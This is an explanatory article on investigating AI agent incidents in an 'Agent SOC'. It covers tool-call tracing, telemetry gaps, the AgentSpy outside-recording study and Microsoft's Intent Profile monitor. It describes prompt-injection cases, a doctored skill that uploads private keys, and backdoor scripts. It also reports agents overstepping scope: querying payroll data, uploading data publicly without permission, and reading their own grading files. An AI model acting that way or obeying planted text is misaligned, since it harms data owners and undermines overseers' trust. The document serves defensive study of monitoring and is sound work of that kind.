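# The Agent Security Operations Centre Analyst: Investigating What AI Agents Did, Why, and on Whose Authority

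## What a security operations centre does, and why AI agents strain it

An Agent Security Operations Centre (Agent SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's AI agents and investigates when one does something it should not have done. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through other software until it completes a task. The Agent SOC takes its name and much of its method from the ordinary security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, sorts security alerts and responds to incidents. Hardly anyone yet holds the title of Agent SOC analyst, and the role is easiest to understand as an extension of the job SOC analysts already do.

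### How an ordinary SOC works

There are thousands of SOCs, and no two have exactly the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. At a small college, someone in IT may do the work alongside other duties, while a large government body may run several SOCs and another to coordinate them. The core work is much the same everywhere. Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, divides it into five steps: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to real threats.

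Collection starts with logs, the time-stamped records that computers and programs write when, for example, an account signs in, a program starts or a file changes. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David S explains that the logs then go into a SIEM (security information and event management) tool, which correlates them, checks them against rules and puts out alerts for analysts to triage. A detection rule is a condition that an engineer has written in advance. A simple one might raise an alert when someone enters ten wrong passwords for an account within a minute and then the right one. Rules are necessary because there are too many logs for people to read. The security pipeline at the messaging company Slack, for example, takes in billions of events a day.

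Most of those events are harmless. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. "Incident" is a narrower term for an occurrence that either endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or violates (or imminently threatens to violate) the law, a security policy or the rules of acceptable use. An analyst often has to do further work to establish whether an adverse event is an incident, and under this definition much of that work concerns who had the authority to do what.

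Many SOCs divide the work into tiers. According to GBHackers, a security trade site, Tier 1 analysts watch the alert queue, triage what arrives and gather the context Tier 2 will need, and Tier 2 analysts correlate data from several sources to work out what happened. Tier 3 analysts, according to Vectra AI's *SOC operations*, hunt for threats that no rule has caught. Triage is the first sorting of an alert, when an analyst decides whether to close it, watch it or escalate it to the next tier. It has to be quick, and the Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Security Operations* allows about 15 minutes per incident for a caseload of 40 to 60 a month. To make such speed safe, MITRE recommends that a SOC define its incident categories, response steps and escalation paths in playbooks beforehand, while leaving analysts some freedom to act on intuition.

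Once an analyst confirms an incident, the SOC moves to incident response, which means containing the damage, removing the cause and restoring what the incident affected. Nelson and colleagues recall that a team could usually finish this within a day or two in 2012, when the institute published the previous edition of its guidance. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### One alert from arrival to closure

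A suspicious login shows how the whole process works. Suppose an employee in Leeds signs in from her desk at nine in the morning, and at half past nine her account signs in from Singapore. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which rates sign-ins by the estimated probability that the account's owner did not authorise them, has a detection for this pattern called atypical travel. An alert appears in the queue, and a Tier 1 analyst opens it.

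Microsoft's *How To* guide to investigating risk recommends that the analyst check ordinary explanations first. The company may route its staff's traffic through a private network with an exit in Singapore, or the employee may be on a list of people who are travelling. The analyst also searches the logs for other accounts with the same unusual characteristics, because one stolen password may be part of a larger theft, and checks what this account has done since. A large download of files from the new location would be a strong sign of compromise. If an attacker might be able to impersonate the employee, the guide recommends immediately forcing a password reset and a second proof of identity, or blocking the account and revoking its tokens, the digital passes that keep a session open after login.

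Once the immediate risk is contained, the investigation can slow down. The analyst, or a Tier 2 colleague, compares the sign-in's application, device, location, network address and browser with the employee's history, and checks whether the company has registered the device. Someone then asks the employee whether she recognises the sign-in, preferably by telephone, because Microsoft warns that an intruder may control her email or chat.

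The case can now close in one of three ways. If she did not sign in, the analyst marks the account as compromised and makes sure the reset and any block are in place. If she did, the alert was a false positive, and the analyst marks the sign-in as safe. If the company's own network triggered the false alarm, the analyst also adds its addresses to a list of known locations to prevent a repeat. Finally, if the detection was correct but the activity was harmless, such as a sign-in by testers the company hired to attack it, the analyst dismisses the risk.

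Nearly every check in this procedure helps establish whether the account's owner was the person using it. Confidently confirming this normally ends the investigation, but it may resolve very little when an AI agent is involved.

### What changes when the user is an agent

*Agentic AI*, a glossary entry from the security training company CyberDefenders, lists the standard parts of an agent: a language model, a set of tools, a memory and the software that runs them in a loop. The model acts through this software by generating a tool call, which is a request to a program or service with arguments (search the tickets, status open, newest first). The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. When a chatbot goes wrong, it produces a bad answer, but an agent with credentials can take a bad action and follow it with another while nobody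 is watching.

Agents often reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. A client on the agent's side sends the request to a server, which passes it to the tool. Splunk's *MCP and the Agentic SOC* traces the path from a human to an agent, the MCP client, the MCP server, a company tool and then a business action. Authority is passed along the same path. The human lets the agent act for them, through either their own account or one made for the agent, and the agent may hand part of the work to a second agent or another service. This series of grants is the delegation chain. Splunk points out that a security team with only the last transaction in its logs misses the chain that produced it. Splunk sells software for collecting such records, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point follows from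 the architecture.

Agents also have a weakness with no close equivalent in ordinary software. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they plant text in a document, email or web page and an agent that reads it treats it as instructions. GRC Outlook's *The AI SOC's Hardest Year* calls such an attack semantic rather than syntactic, because the danger lies in what the words mean and there may be no malicious code for a scanner to find.

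A hypothetical company gives its customer-support agent permission to read tickets, look up customer records and send email. A ticket arrives containing an instruction to send the full customer list to an outside address "for verification". The agent reads the ticket, queries the customer database, as it does hundreds of times a day, and emails the list to that address. Each action is permitted, the agent uses its own account, and no one has stolen a password. The harm comes from the order of the actions and the purpose they served, and a SOC analyst can't see either in any single log entry.

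Earnest (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue*, a post for the software company OpenText, describes a similar general pattern, in which an agent with valid access uses approved tools and its activity is logged but triggers few alerts or none. He compares the misbehaving agent to an insider, an employee who abuses access that the company gave them. The logs may not even show that an agent was involved. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat at the 2026 RSA Conference that under most default settings an agent running a person's browser looks the same as the person running it. To tell them apart, an analyst has to trace whether the browser was launched from the desktop or by an AI application, and many organisations do not collect data that detailed.

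An AI agent can cause a security problem without an attacker. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a large financial firm that put an AI analyst into its own SOC. While investigating a phishing email, the agent queried human-resources and payroll data to gather full context on an employee. Its access was broad enough to allow this and its prompt was vague enough to suggest it, but nobody had approved that scope. Only an audit revealed the queries. Patel does not name the firm, so the account is hard to check, but such a case requires only broad permissions and a vaguely worded task. It also may not meet the official definition of an incident. The agent had been given access, so whether it acted "without lawful authority" is arguable, and it broke a policy only if the firm had one that covered the case.

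Better rules can help up to a point. *Agent SOC System Design* (2026), from one developer's project, AegisAgent, specifies a rule for the kind of sequence in the support example. The rule fires when an agent reads sensitive data and then, within 300 seconds and in the same run, sends something outside or changes something there. It would catch the theft of the customer list, but it would also fire when the support agent does its job by looking up a customer's account and emailing the customer about it. It would miss an agent that waited six minutes or passed the list to a second agent to send. Another rule in the same design blocks any system change triggered by untrusted outside text. This rule is harder to get around, but a support agent spends its day acting on text from outside. For authenticated customers, the design therefore calls for human approval of such actions, which sacrifices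 some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

The other approach is to learn what is normal and flag departures from it. MITRE advised SOCs in 2022 to learn the typical behaviour of users and of services that communicate with one another. But when VentureBeat reviewed vendors' announcements from around the 2026 conference, it found no vendor with a ready-made baseline of agent behaviour. CrowdStrike has since announced a feature that, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control*, learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner and flags deviations even where no policy forbids them. It is not yet clear how well this works. An agent's tasks may change from one day to the next, so an unusual action may only mean a new assignment. The support agent's damaging email, on the other hand, might not be flagged, because it would be one among hundreds.

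The threat is partly familiar. Employees have always been able to misuse access they legitimately hold, and SOCs have investigated them for it. Zaitsev told VentureBeat that security teams have known what to do for five, ten or fifteen years and should now do it. Much of the remedy is indeed old advice, including an inventory of agents, narrow permissions and logs that identify who acted. Agents change investigation more than prevention. In the login case, the analyst could phone the employee and largely rely on her answer. An agent will also generate an explanation when asked, but that explanation is more output from the system under investigation, so the analyst has to check it against the other evidence.

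### Five planes of evidence

The records that could support such a check are kept in different places. We can sort them into five layers, or planes, each with its own logs and often its own owner within the organisation.

| Plane | What the records cover | In the support-ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's standing orders, the user's request and the material the agent read | The ticket with the planted line |
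| Tool calls | Each request, its arguments, its result and the order of events | The ticket search, the database query, the email |
| Identity | Accounts, tokens and grants of authority | The agent's own account and the person who authorised its access |
| Data | Which information the agent read, changed or moved, and how sensitive it was | The customer list and the address that received it |
| Infrastructure | Hosts, running programs and network connections | The machine that ran the agent and its connection to the mail server |

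An analyst could investigate the login alert using mostly the identity plane, plus the device and network address from the infrastructure plane. In the support case, the identity records would look normal. The tool-call and data planes would show that the list was sent out, and the instruction plane would show where the idea to send it came from.

This division into five planes is a working one, and no standard division exists. AegisAgent divides its planes by timing, with an inline plane that decides within 75 milliseconds whether an action may go ahead and an asynchronous plane that looks for patterns afterwards. According to DQ Channels, CrowdStrike's investigations draw on endpoints (such as laptops and servers), identity, online applications, cloud and network, where security products already collect data. The five planes put more weight on instructions, because a conventional SOC has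 seldom had a reason to keep them.

### "Agent SOC" and "agentic SOC"

An Agent SOC investigates what AI agents do, and could do so entirely with human analysts and conventional software. The similar but more common term "agentic SOC" refers to a SOC that uses AI agents to do its own work. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* defines it as a model of security operations in which agents triage alerts, gather evidence, form hypotheses and propose or carry out responses under human oversight.

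The agentic SOC is well established as a product category and, in places, as a practice. The motive is workload. In an infographic promoting its security agents, Google cites a figure of 67 per cent for analysts who cannot investigate all the alerts they receive in a day. Microsoft reports that agents automate 75 per cent of phishing and malware investigations in the live environments where it has tested them. Slack started in May 2025 with a prototype that was little more than a 300-word prompt, and went on to build a service that investigates alerts. Vendors have also adopted the name. ReversingLabs' *How to build effective agentic SOCs* mentions an Agentic SOC Alliance, and Zscaler now sells a product under the name, according to Help Net Security's *Zscaler Agentic SOC combines AI agents with zero trust telemetry* (2026). Vectra AI argues that the term should refer to an operating model,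 not a product, but acknowledges that the name is contested.

The two ideas also overlap in practice. CrowdStrike sells its detection of misbehaving agents, which is Agent SOC work, under the heading "Agentic SOC". The AI analyst in Patel's story was a tool of an agentic SOC, but it had become a case for an Agent SOC to investigate.

The "agent SOC", in the sense of a SOC that watches AI agents, is still mostly a proposal. The clearest use of the term is in AegisAgent's design document, which presents the project as doing for AI agents what Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, does for computers. By the project's own account in June 2026, detection and correlation worked, but automatic response was unfinished and the analysts' dashboard was a mock-up. The project is a serious attempt to develop the idea, but it isn't evidence that organisations have set up such teams.

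Job adverts are consistent with this. D3 Security's *The SOC Rebuild Index* (2026) coded 665 American security-operations postings from August 2026 and found no analyst post with AI in its title at any employer that uses security products but does not sell them. It did find 25 postings for AI security engineers. About 11 per cent of the postings described what the company calls agentic-era work, which it defines as building, running or checking AI-driven security operations, so these postings also belong to the agentic SOC. D3 Security sells automation for SOCs and has reason to see a market in transition, which makes its finding of no such analyst posts more credible.

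No advert for an "Agent SOC analyst" seems to exist under that name, but existing adverts cover parts of the role. 7AI, which sells security agents, wants human analysts to check its agents' investigations for accuracy and completeness. That is supervision of an agentic SOC, although the skill of checking an agent's work would carry over. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* deals with agents themselves, but the engineer builds isolation, access controls and monitoring pipelines, and the listed duties do not include investigating incidents. A cyber defence analyst post on Jobverse is ordinary SOC work with AI-assisted triage added. The nearest match is isecjobs' *AI Security Analyst*, whose duties include monitoring AI environments for suspicious activity, investigating AI security incidents and finding their root causes, but also policy writing, threat modelling and design reviews.

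## Reconstructing a chain of tool calls

An analyst investigating an agent usually learns about the last step first, such as money going to the wrong account or a private file turning up on a public website. The analyst then has to work out how the agent got there. A response guide from SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, recommends doing this with a decision trace, a step-by-step reconstruction of what the agent had to work with, what it chose and what result it got.

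The trace deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Most commercial agents record their prompts, tool calls and results, but not the computation that connects them, so SC Media advises teams not to require evidence they won't be able to collect. Some platforms do supply summaries of the reasoning, but the guide treats these only as a useful supplement because nobody has verified that they match what the model computed. The guide isn't entirely consistent, since it later asks for logs that capture why the agent made each decision. Its earlier advice is more realistic, because a log can record what information an agent had when it made a choice, but the analyst has to infer the reason.

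### A payment to the wrong account

An invented example shows how the method works. A manufacturer uses an accounts-payable agent to process supplier invoices and a treasury agent to release money from its bank account. At 9:14 a.m., the accounts-payable agent starts work on an approved invoice for $18,400 from a supplier, Halden Paper. The job takes 14 tool calls and 40 seconds. At call 6, the agent reads a message, apparently from Halden, with new bank details. At call 9, it hands the work to the treasury agent, which pays the invoice at call 12. Twenty minutes later, Halden's bookkeeper phones because the payment notice names a bank account that Halden does not own.

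The manufacturer's written procedure requires a member of staff to phone the supplier, on the number already on file, before anyone edits the supplier's bank details.

SC Media's guide lists six "objects" of evidence that a team should collect after an agent incident. In the Halden case, each could prove something different.

| Evidence object | What it could prove | What would remain uncertain |
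|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The agent had the supplier's message before it when it acted | Whether the message caused the action |
| Tool and capability inventory | The agent was able to edit supplier records | Whether anyone intended it to have that ability |
| Action log with decision trace | The order of the calls, with their arguments and results | Why the model chose each call |
| Authority and delegation record | Who started the work, and what authority each agent held | Whether the agents used that authority as its owner intended |
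| Output and downstream propagation log | Where the money, the notice and the altered data went | Effects inside the bank or other outside companies |
| Configuration snapshot | Which model, instructions and settings were in force | Whether a recent change to them mattered, unless an older snapshot exists |

To judge whether a call was out of place, the analyst also needs to know the agent's task envelope, meaning the tools, data, limits and purpose approved for the task. SC Media says companies should ideally keep this in a registry of agents, but that most lack one with enough detail. As a stopgap, it suggests a hand-maintained list of the agents involved in high-consequence work, with their identities, tools and owners.

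### From the complaint to the first divergence

Some of the evidence can disappear within minutes, so the analyst saves that first. A running agent holds its conversation in memory and may shorten older messages to make room for new ones. Its access tokens expire, and the temporary machine it runs on may shut down when it finishes. Killing the agent immediately could destroy some of this evidence, but leaving it running could allow another bad payment. A sensible compromise is to revoke its ability to pay and to edit records, pause it, and then copy its conversation, temporary files, instructions and settings. Stored logs are less urgent, but they expire too. *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*, from the AI monitoring vendor Arthur, advises teams to preserve the relevant records before the retention period ends.

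The analyst then has to identify the run, a single execution of an agent from start to finish. The accounts-payable agent may complete hundreds of runs a day under the same name and account. Halden's complaint includes a payment reference, and the treasury agent's log contains the call that returned it. The same log identifies the handover that started the treasury agent's work, and the analyst can trace that handover to one run of the accounts-payable agent.

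Sorting log entries by timestamp can put events in the wrong order, because each agent's machine uses its own clock. If the treasury agent's clock is slow, for example, that agent may appear to find the new account number in Halden's record at 15.4 seconds, about two seconds before the accounts-payable agent enters it at 17.5. An analyst relying on those timestamps would naturally conclude that someone else had changed the record.

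The messages between the agents make it possible to correct the error. The accounts-payable agent sent the handover at 24.0 seconds by its own clock, and the treasury agent logged its arrival at 13.2. A message can't arrive before it leaves, so the treasury clock must be at least 10.8 seconds slow. The treasury agent's reply left at 25.6 seconds by the treasury clock and arrived at 36.8 by the other, so the treasury clock can be at most 11.2 seconds slow. The analyst adds 11 seconds to every treasury timestamp, which is accurate to within 0.2 seconds, and gets this trace:

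| Call | Seconds | Agent | What it chose | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Accounts payable | List invoices due | Halden Paper, 18,400 dollars, approved |
| 2 | 2.1 | Accounts payable | Open the invoice | Amount and order number |
| 3 | 4.6 | Accounts payable | Open the purchase order | Amount matches |
| 4 | 7.0 | Accounts payable | Open the delivery note | Goods received |
| 5 | 9.8 | Accounts payable | Read Halden's supplier record | Bank account ending 2207 |
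| 6 | 13.1 | Accounts payable | Read the latest message from Halden | New bank account ending 9951 |
| 7 | 17.5 | Accounts payable | Change the account in the supplier record to 9951 | Saved |
| 8 | 20.3 | Accounts payable | Create a payment request to 9951 | Request created |
| 9 | 24.0 | Accounts payable | Hand the request to the treasury agent | Payment reference, at 36.8 seconds |
| 10 | 26.4 | Treasury | Read Halden's supplier record | Bank account ending 9951 |
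| 11 | 29.2 | Treasury | Compare the request with the record | Match |
| 12 | 32.5 | Treasury | Pay 18,400 dollars to 9951 | Bank accepts the payment |
| 13 | 34.9 | Treasury | Mark the invoice as paid | Saved |
| 14 | 38.4 | Accounts payable | Email a payment notice to Halden's address on file | Sent at 40.0 seconds |

At each step, an agent had its instructions, whatever started its work and the results of its own earlier calls. The treasury agent therefore had the payment request and the supplier record, but never the message with the new bank details.

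So far the trace comes from the agents' own logs. The analyst next joins it to records from the mail server, the accounting system and the bank, using whatever identifiers they share. A run identifier connects the calls within one execution, and a session identifier can connect several runs in the same conversation. An outside system may store neither. The accounting system's log might show only that the account "ap-agent" changed Halden's bank details at 9:14:17. This proves only that something using that credential made the change. If several runs share an account, the analyst also has to match the time, the supplier and the new value, or find a token that only one run held. SC Media suggests checking in advance that the company's systems can trace any credential in use to a person within two minutes.

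After joining the records, the analyst works backwards from the harm. The payment at call 12 followed a successful check at call 11, which correctly compared the request with the supplier record. That record contained the wrong account number because of what the accounts-payable agent did at call 7. The agent had an old account number from the company's own records and a new one from an email, and it overwrote the old number without the telephone call that the procedure required. Call 6 supplied the bad information, but reading a supplier's messages is an ordinary part of processing invoices. Call 7 is therefore the first divergence, and the input from call 6 probably caused it. Whether the agent's purpose had changed by then and whether it had authority to edit the record are separate questions.

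An analyst who stopped at call 12 might have blamed the treasury agent and recommended a stricter check. That check would have passed too, because the first agent had just overwritten the data the check relied on.

A divergence can occur without an attacker. SC Media lists misread parameters and poor tool selection among the common causes, along with safety instructions that drop out when a conversation grows too long for the model. A tool's limitations can also cause one. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which an agent had already retrieved the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission. It did so to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. The upload is hard for an analyst to understand without knowing what that tool required.

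The last step is to trace the effects of the agent's actions. In the Halden case, recovering the 18,400 dollars would not be enough. The supplier record still contains the wrong account, so the next payment will go there too, and the ledger shows the real debt as paid. SC Media recommends starting from the agent's direct actions, following any automatic processes they triggered, and working out which changes can be reversed. Arthur says the reported case is rarely the only one, and advises using session and user identifiers to find every interaction that involved the agent. Here that means searching for other runs that read the same message or paid the same account.

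An analyst can check fourteen calls by hand, but an agent can make hundreds within seconds, as SC Media points out. At that scale, software has to assemble the trace and pick out the steps that need human attention, which requires logs in a consistent format.

### What standard telemetry records and omits

The nearest thing to a common format is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification from an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. As of April 2026, a span for a tool call should give the tool's name and, if available, an identifier for that call. The companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier when there is one. These fields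 would help an analyst with several of the joins in the Halden case.

Software that follows the conventions should not record a tool's arguments or results, the agent's instructions, or the messages to and from the model unless a developer switches those fields on. OpenTelemetry gives reasons including storage costs, privacy rules and the need to limit who can read sensitive data. For production systems with these concerns, it recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span.

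With default settings, the Halden trace would contain only 14 tool names and their times. It would give an analyst a useful lead by showing that the agent read a message and then edited a supplier record, but it would omit the message, the account numbers and the sum. The analyst could recover much of this from the mail server and the accounting system. The trace would also omit the agent's instructions at the time, which might not be recorded anywhere else.

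Microsoft describes the same trade-off from the investigator's side. To protect privacy, AI systems often keep few logs, delete them early and strip out identifying details, which leaves less evidence of what a user saw or what data the model accessed. Microsoft urges companies to decide how to balance privacy and evidence before an incident. Amazon Web Services (2026), in a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that its customers lack prompt logs and agent decision traces, and warns, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." This is slightly too strong, because other systems may hold copies, as the mail server does in the Halden case, but it is true of anything that exists only inside the agent.

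Even full recording would not show who was responsible. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit a developer who wants to know which version of the software ran, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised it to act and under what limits. In the Halden case, the agent identifiers would distinguish the accounts-payable agent from the treasury agent but would not identify the employee who let one instruct the other.

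*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes recording some of this before deployment, in an inventory of what an agent may do, including its tools, credentials, approval requirements and power to delegate. The inventory also covers which logs the company keeps, for how long and how well it protects them from tampering, so that a reviewer can judge in advance whether an investigation would be possible. Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents in this format and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or switching off logging. Their software identified the type of change every time. This was a fairly easy test because each change appeared in the inventory itself. An undeclared change to a live agent would be much harder to catch.

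The conventions are also still changing. According to a history of the standard by Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old format until someone opts in to the new one, so a company may be missing these fields without realising it. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* notes that the project moved the AI conventions out of its core repository in June 2026, and TrueFoundry found that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. An analyst with agents from several vendors should therefore expect to translate between formats.

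Records can also go missing without warning. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out on its blog that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system has stopped reporting. Comparing records can help distinguish the two. For example, if the span for call 7 were missing, the analyst would still see different account numbers at calls 5 and 10 and would know to look for an edit between them.

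### The agent's transcript and records made outside it

A transcript is the agent's own record of its messages, tool calls, results and, where kept, written reasoning. It is the most convenient source for a decision trace, but its smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script printed, but may not include the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. Bühler and colleagues add that some model providers encrypt the reasoning, which leaves only the actions. They also note that a transcript is only as reliable as the agent is cooperative, since an agent could omit or falsify entries.

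Their system, AgentSpy, therefore records the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and logs system calls from the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. As an example, Bühler and colleagues describe a doctored "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The skill is for checking citations, with an added instruction to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server before doing the expected check. The transcript contains only one command, which finished successfully, but the system-call log shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to the outside server.

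The authors first tested whether such records can characterise what an agent does. They used 77 tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench, three models and three runs of each task. They reduced each run to the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, and compared runs by the proportions of each. For a given type of resource, with *p* as a resource's share of run *a* or run *b*, the similarity is

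sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ) / Σ max(*p*ₐ, *p*ᵦ)

A score of 1 means two runs used the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 means they had none in common. For example, a run that contacts server A ten times and server B twice scores 1 against a run that contacts A twenty times and B four times. AgentSpy averages the scores for commands, files and hosts. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, runs in a set from the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included a different task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the average scores were 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed sets.

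That 0.60 also matters to an analyst who wants to test an explanation by running the agent again. In the Halden case, the analyst could repeat the run in a test environment without the supplier's message and see whether the agent still edits the record. But agents' behaviour varies a good deal between runs of the same task, so one repeat would prove little. The analyst would need several runs with the message and several without.

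The researchers then looked for behaviour that a correct result had hidden. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently reviewed AgentSpy's reports on these and disagreed about only two. They flagged 16 combinations, or 18 per cent, because at least one run did something unrelated to the task. In six of these, the agent had read the files used to grade it. Fifteen combinations, some of them also among the 16, had a run that reached the answer without the skill's guidance. What counts as "unrelated" is a matter of judgement. One flagged run had searched the web while checking whether citations were real, which many people would consider part of the job. Reading the grading files is a clearer problem, and checking the final answers would not have revealed it.

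Bühler and colleagues separately tested whether AgentSpy could detect attacks, using one case from each of five categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran each case five times with an instruction to execute the malicious script and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent used an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AgentSpy checked individual system calls against fixed rules, such as one against opening private keys. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those attacks. It raised no false alerts in the other 32 runs.

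All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's address to the list of places a software project can send its code. The agent never sent anything there, so the only change during the run was an edit to a file the agent was allowed to change. The overall detection rate of 78 per cent therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks, and would have been lower with more backdoors. Call 7 in the Halden case is similar, because editing a supplier record is routine and the damage comes when somebody pays the new account.

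The study used only one agent program, Codex. AgentSpy tests agents in a prepared environment and can't recover system calls from a past run that nobody recorded. But similar recording is possible in production because AgentSpy relies on existing Linux monitoring tools. The study found no significant slowdown from these tools, although with ten runs per condition it could have detected only a large one. OpenTelemetry has also released version 1.0.0 of a tool that observes running Linux applications without changes to their source code.

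Outside recording helps more when the agent acts on its own machine than when it acts through remote services. A coding agent does much of its work on its own machine, where a system-call log records each file it accesses and program it runs. The accounts-payable agent works mostly through remote services. A system-call log would show that its machine connected to the accounting system at 17.5 seconds, but it normally wouldn't show the new account number, because the connection would be encrypted. To confirm call 7 independently of the agent, the analyst would need the accounting system's record of the edit.

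## Testing whether purpose or authority changed

In the Halden trace, the first divergence is at call 7, where the accounts-payable agent overwrote the supplier's bank account without the telephone call that the manufacturer's procedure requires. The trace alone doesn't show why the agent did this or whether it had the authority to. Purpose and authority need separate tests because an agent can pursue the goal its owner set using authority that nobody meant it to have, or use properly granted authority for a purpose that nobody approved.

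### Intent as a comparison with an approved purpose

An analyst can't observe an agent's intent directly, so the practical approach is to compare what the agent did with a purpose that someone approved beforehand. If its actions make sense only as the pursuit of some other goal, the analyst can infer that its intent shifted. Forrester, a research and advisory company, similarly defines an agent's intent as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path of actions the agent selects over time. It stresses that a prompt is not intent, since a user often states only a goal and leaves the agent to decide how to reach it.

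Forrester divides intent into five layers. In the Halden case, they might look like this:

| Layer | What it covers | In the Halden case |
|---|---|---|
| Maker intent | What the makers designed the agent to do | Match invoices with orders and deliveries, and request payment |
| Organisational intent | Why the company deployed it | Pay suppliers promptly without paying the wrong people |
| Role intent | What this user or function may ask for | The accounts team may ask for payment of approved invoices |
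| User intent | What the person wants to accomplish | The finance manager wants Halden paid |
| Agent intent | Which path of actions the agent selected | Change the account on file, then have the invoice paid to it |

An analyst can fill in most of this table from documents and interviews before opening a log, since only the agent's own row depends on the trace. Forrester also separates task adherence from goal adherence, and this distinction is useful in the Halden run. The agent completed its task by matching the invoice, requesting the payment and sending a notice, but it failed at the goal because Halden still hasn't received the money.

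Besides a list of layers, the analyst needs a rule for which one prevails when they conflict. For example, the agent's instructions might require it to keep supplier records up to date while the company's procedure forbids unverified changes.

### Microsoft's Intent Profile

Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft propose such a rule in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026). They derive an agent's approved purpose from three sources, which in descending order of authority are the organisation's policies, the agent's role, and the instructions and tools its developers gave it. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it can't permit what a higher one forbids. The user's request is not a source, because the user may be mistaken or malicious.

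A language model reads these sources and writes an Intent Profile with five parts: the agent's purpose, the work it may do, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may use, and what it must refuse or pass to someone else. For the accounts-payable agent, the last part would include the rule about telephoning suppliers. It would belong there even if nobody had put it in the agent's instructions, because it is company policy.

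The profile then becomes the standard for judging a run. The function *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) takes the agent's action *a*ₜ at step *t*, the context *h*ₜ it has at that point, and the profile *P*. It equals 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 if it is not. The run preserves intent if *C* = 1 at every step. If *C* = 0 at any step, the run shows what Copty and colleagues call Intent Drift. An agent that reads a malicious email and carries on with its work has therefore not drifted, but a permitted tool call can be drift if it serves the wrong purpose.

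By this definition, call 7 is drift, even though the agent may have been trying to pay Halden the whole time. The term therefore covers an agent that breaks a rule while pursuing its original goal, as well as one whose goal changes.

To test whether a profile helps, the researchers built a benchmark of requests to agents, divided into four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's purpose. Out-of-scope requests don't fit it but are made in good faith. Abusive requests are deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, and malicious requests have an explicit attack goal, such as stealing data. The same text can fall into different classes depending on which agent receives it. For example, a request to analyse a prompt-injection attack may be benign for a security agent but not for a travel-booking agent.

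The team assigned each sample's correct class before a language model wrote the text, so the model could not choose the class. Of 1,000 candidates, 11 failed automatic checks and a second model rejected 102, which left 887 samples across 35 agents. Human reviewers checked 100 of these and found 98 correctly labelled.

Another model then had to sort the samples. Its score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of a classifier's picks that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

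| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | F1 on out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|
| The request and its context only | 43% | 2% |
| The same, plus the raw policies and configuration | 45% | 8% |
| The request and its context, plus the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

The raw documents hardly helped, even though the profile was drawn from them. The 34-point gain came from organising that material. Resampling the agents gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29.5 to 39.0 points, so a few unusual agents do not explain the gain. Most of the improvement on out-of-scope requests came from cases the classifier had previously passed as benign. This matters to an Agent SOC because such requests contain no attack for a conventional detector to recognise.

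This experiment classified requests, but an analyst usually has to judge what an agent has already done. A second experiment, closer to that job, used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which simulated agents handle office work, travel, banking and messaging while attackers plant instructions in their data. AgentDojo records whether each attack achieved its aim, and monitors had to identify the 2,480 successful attacks among more than 10,000 runs. The monitor with a profile scored 94.9 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen successful attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other run. The score was 89.7 per cent with raw configuration instead of a profile.

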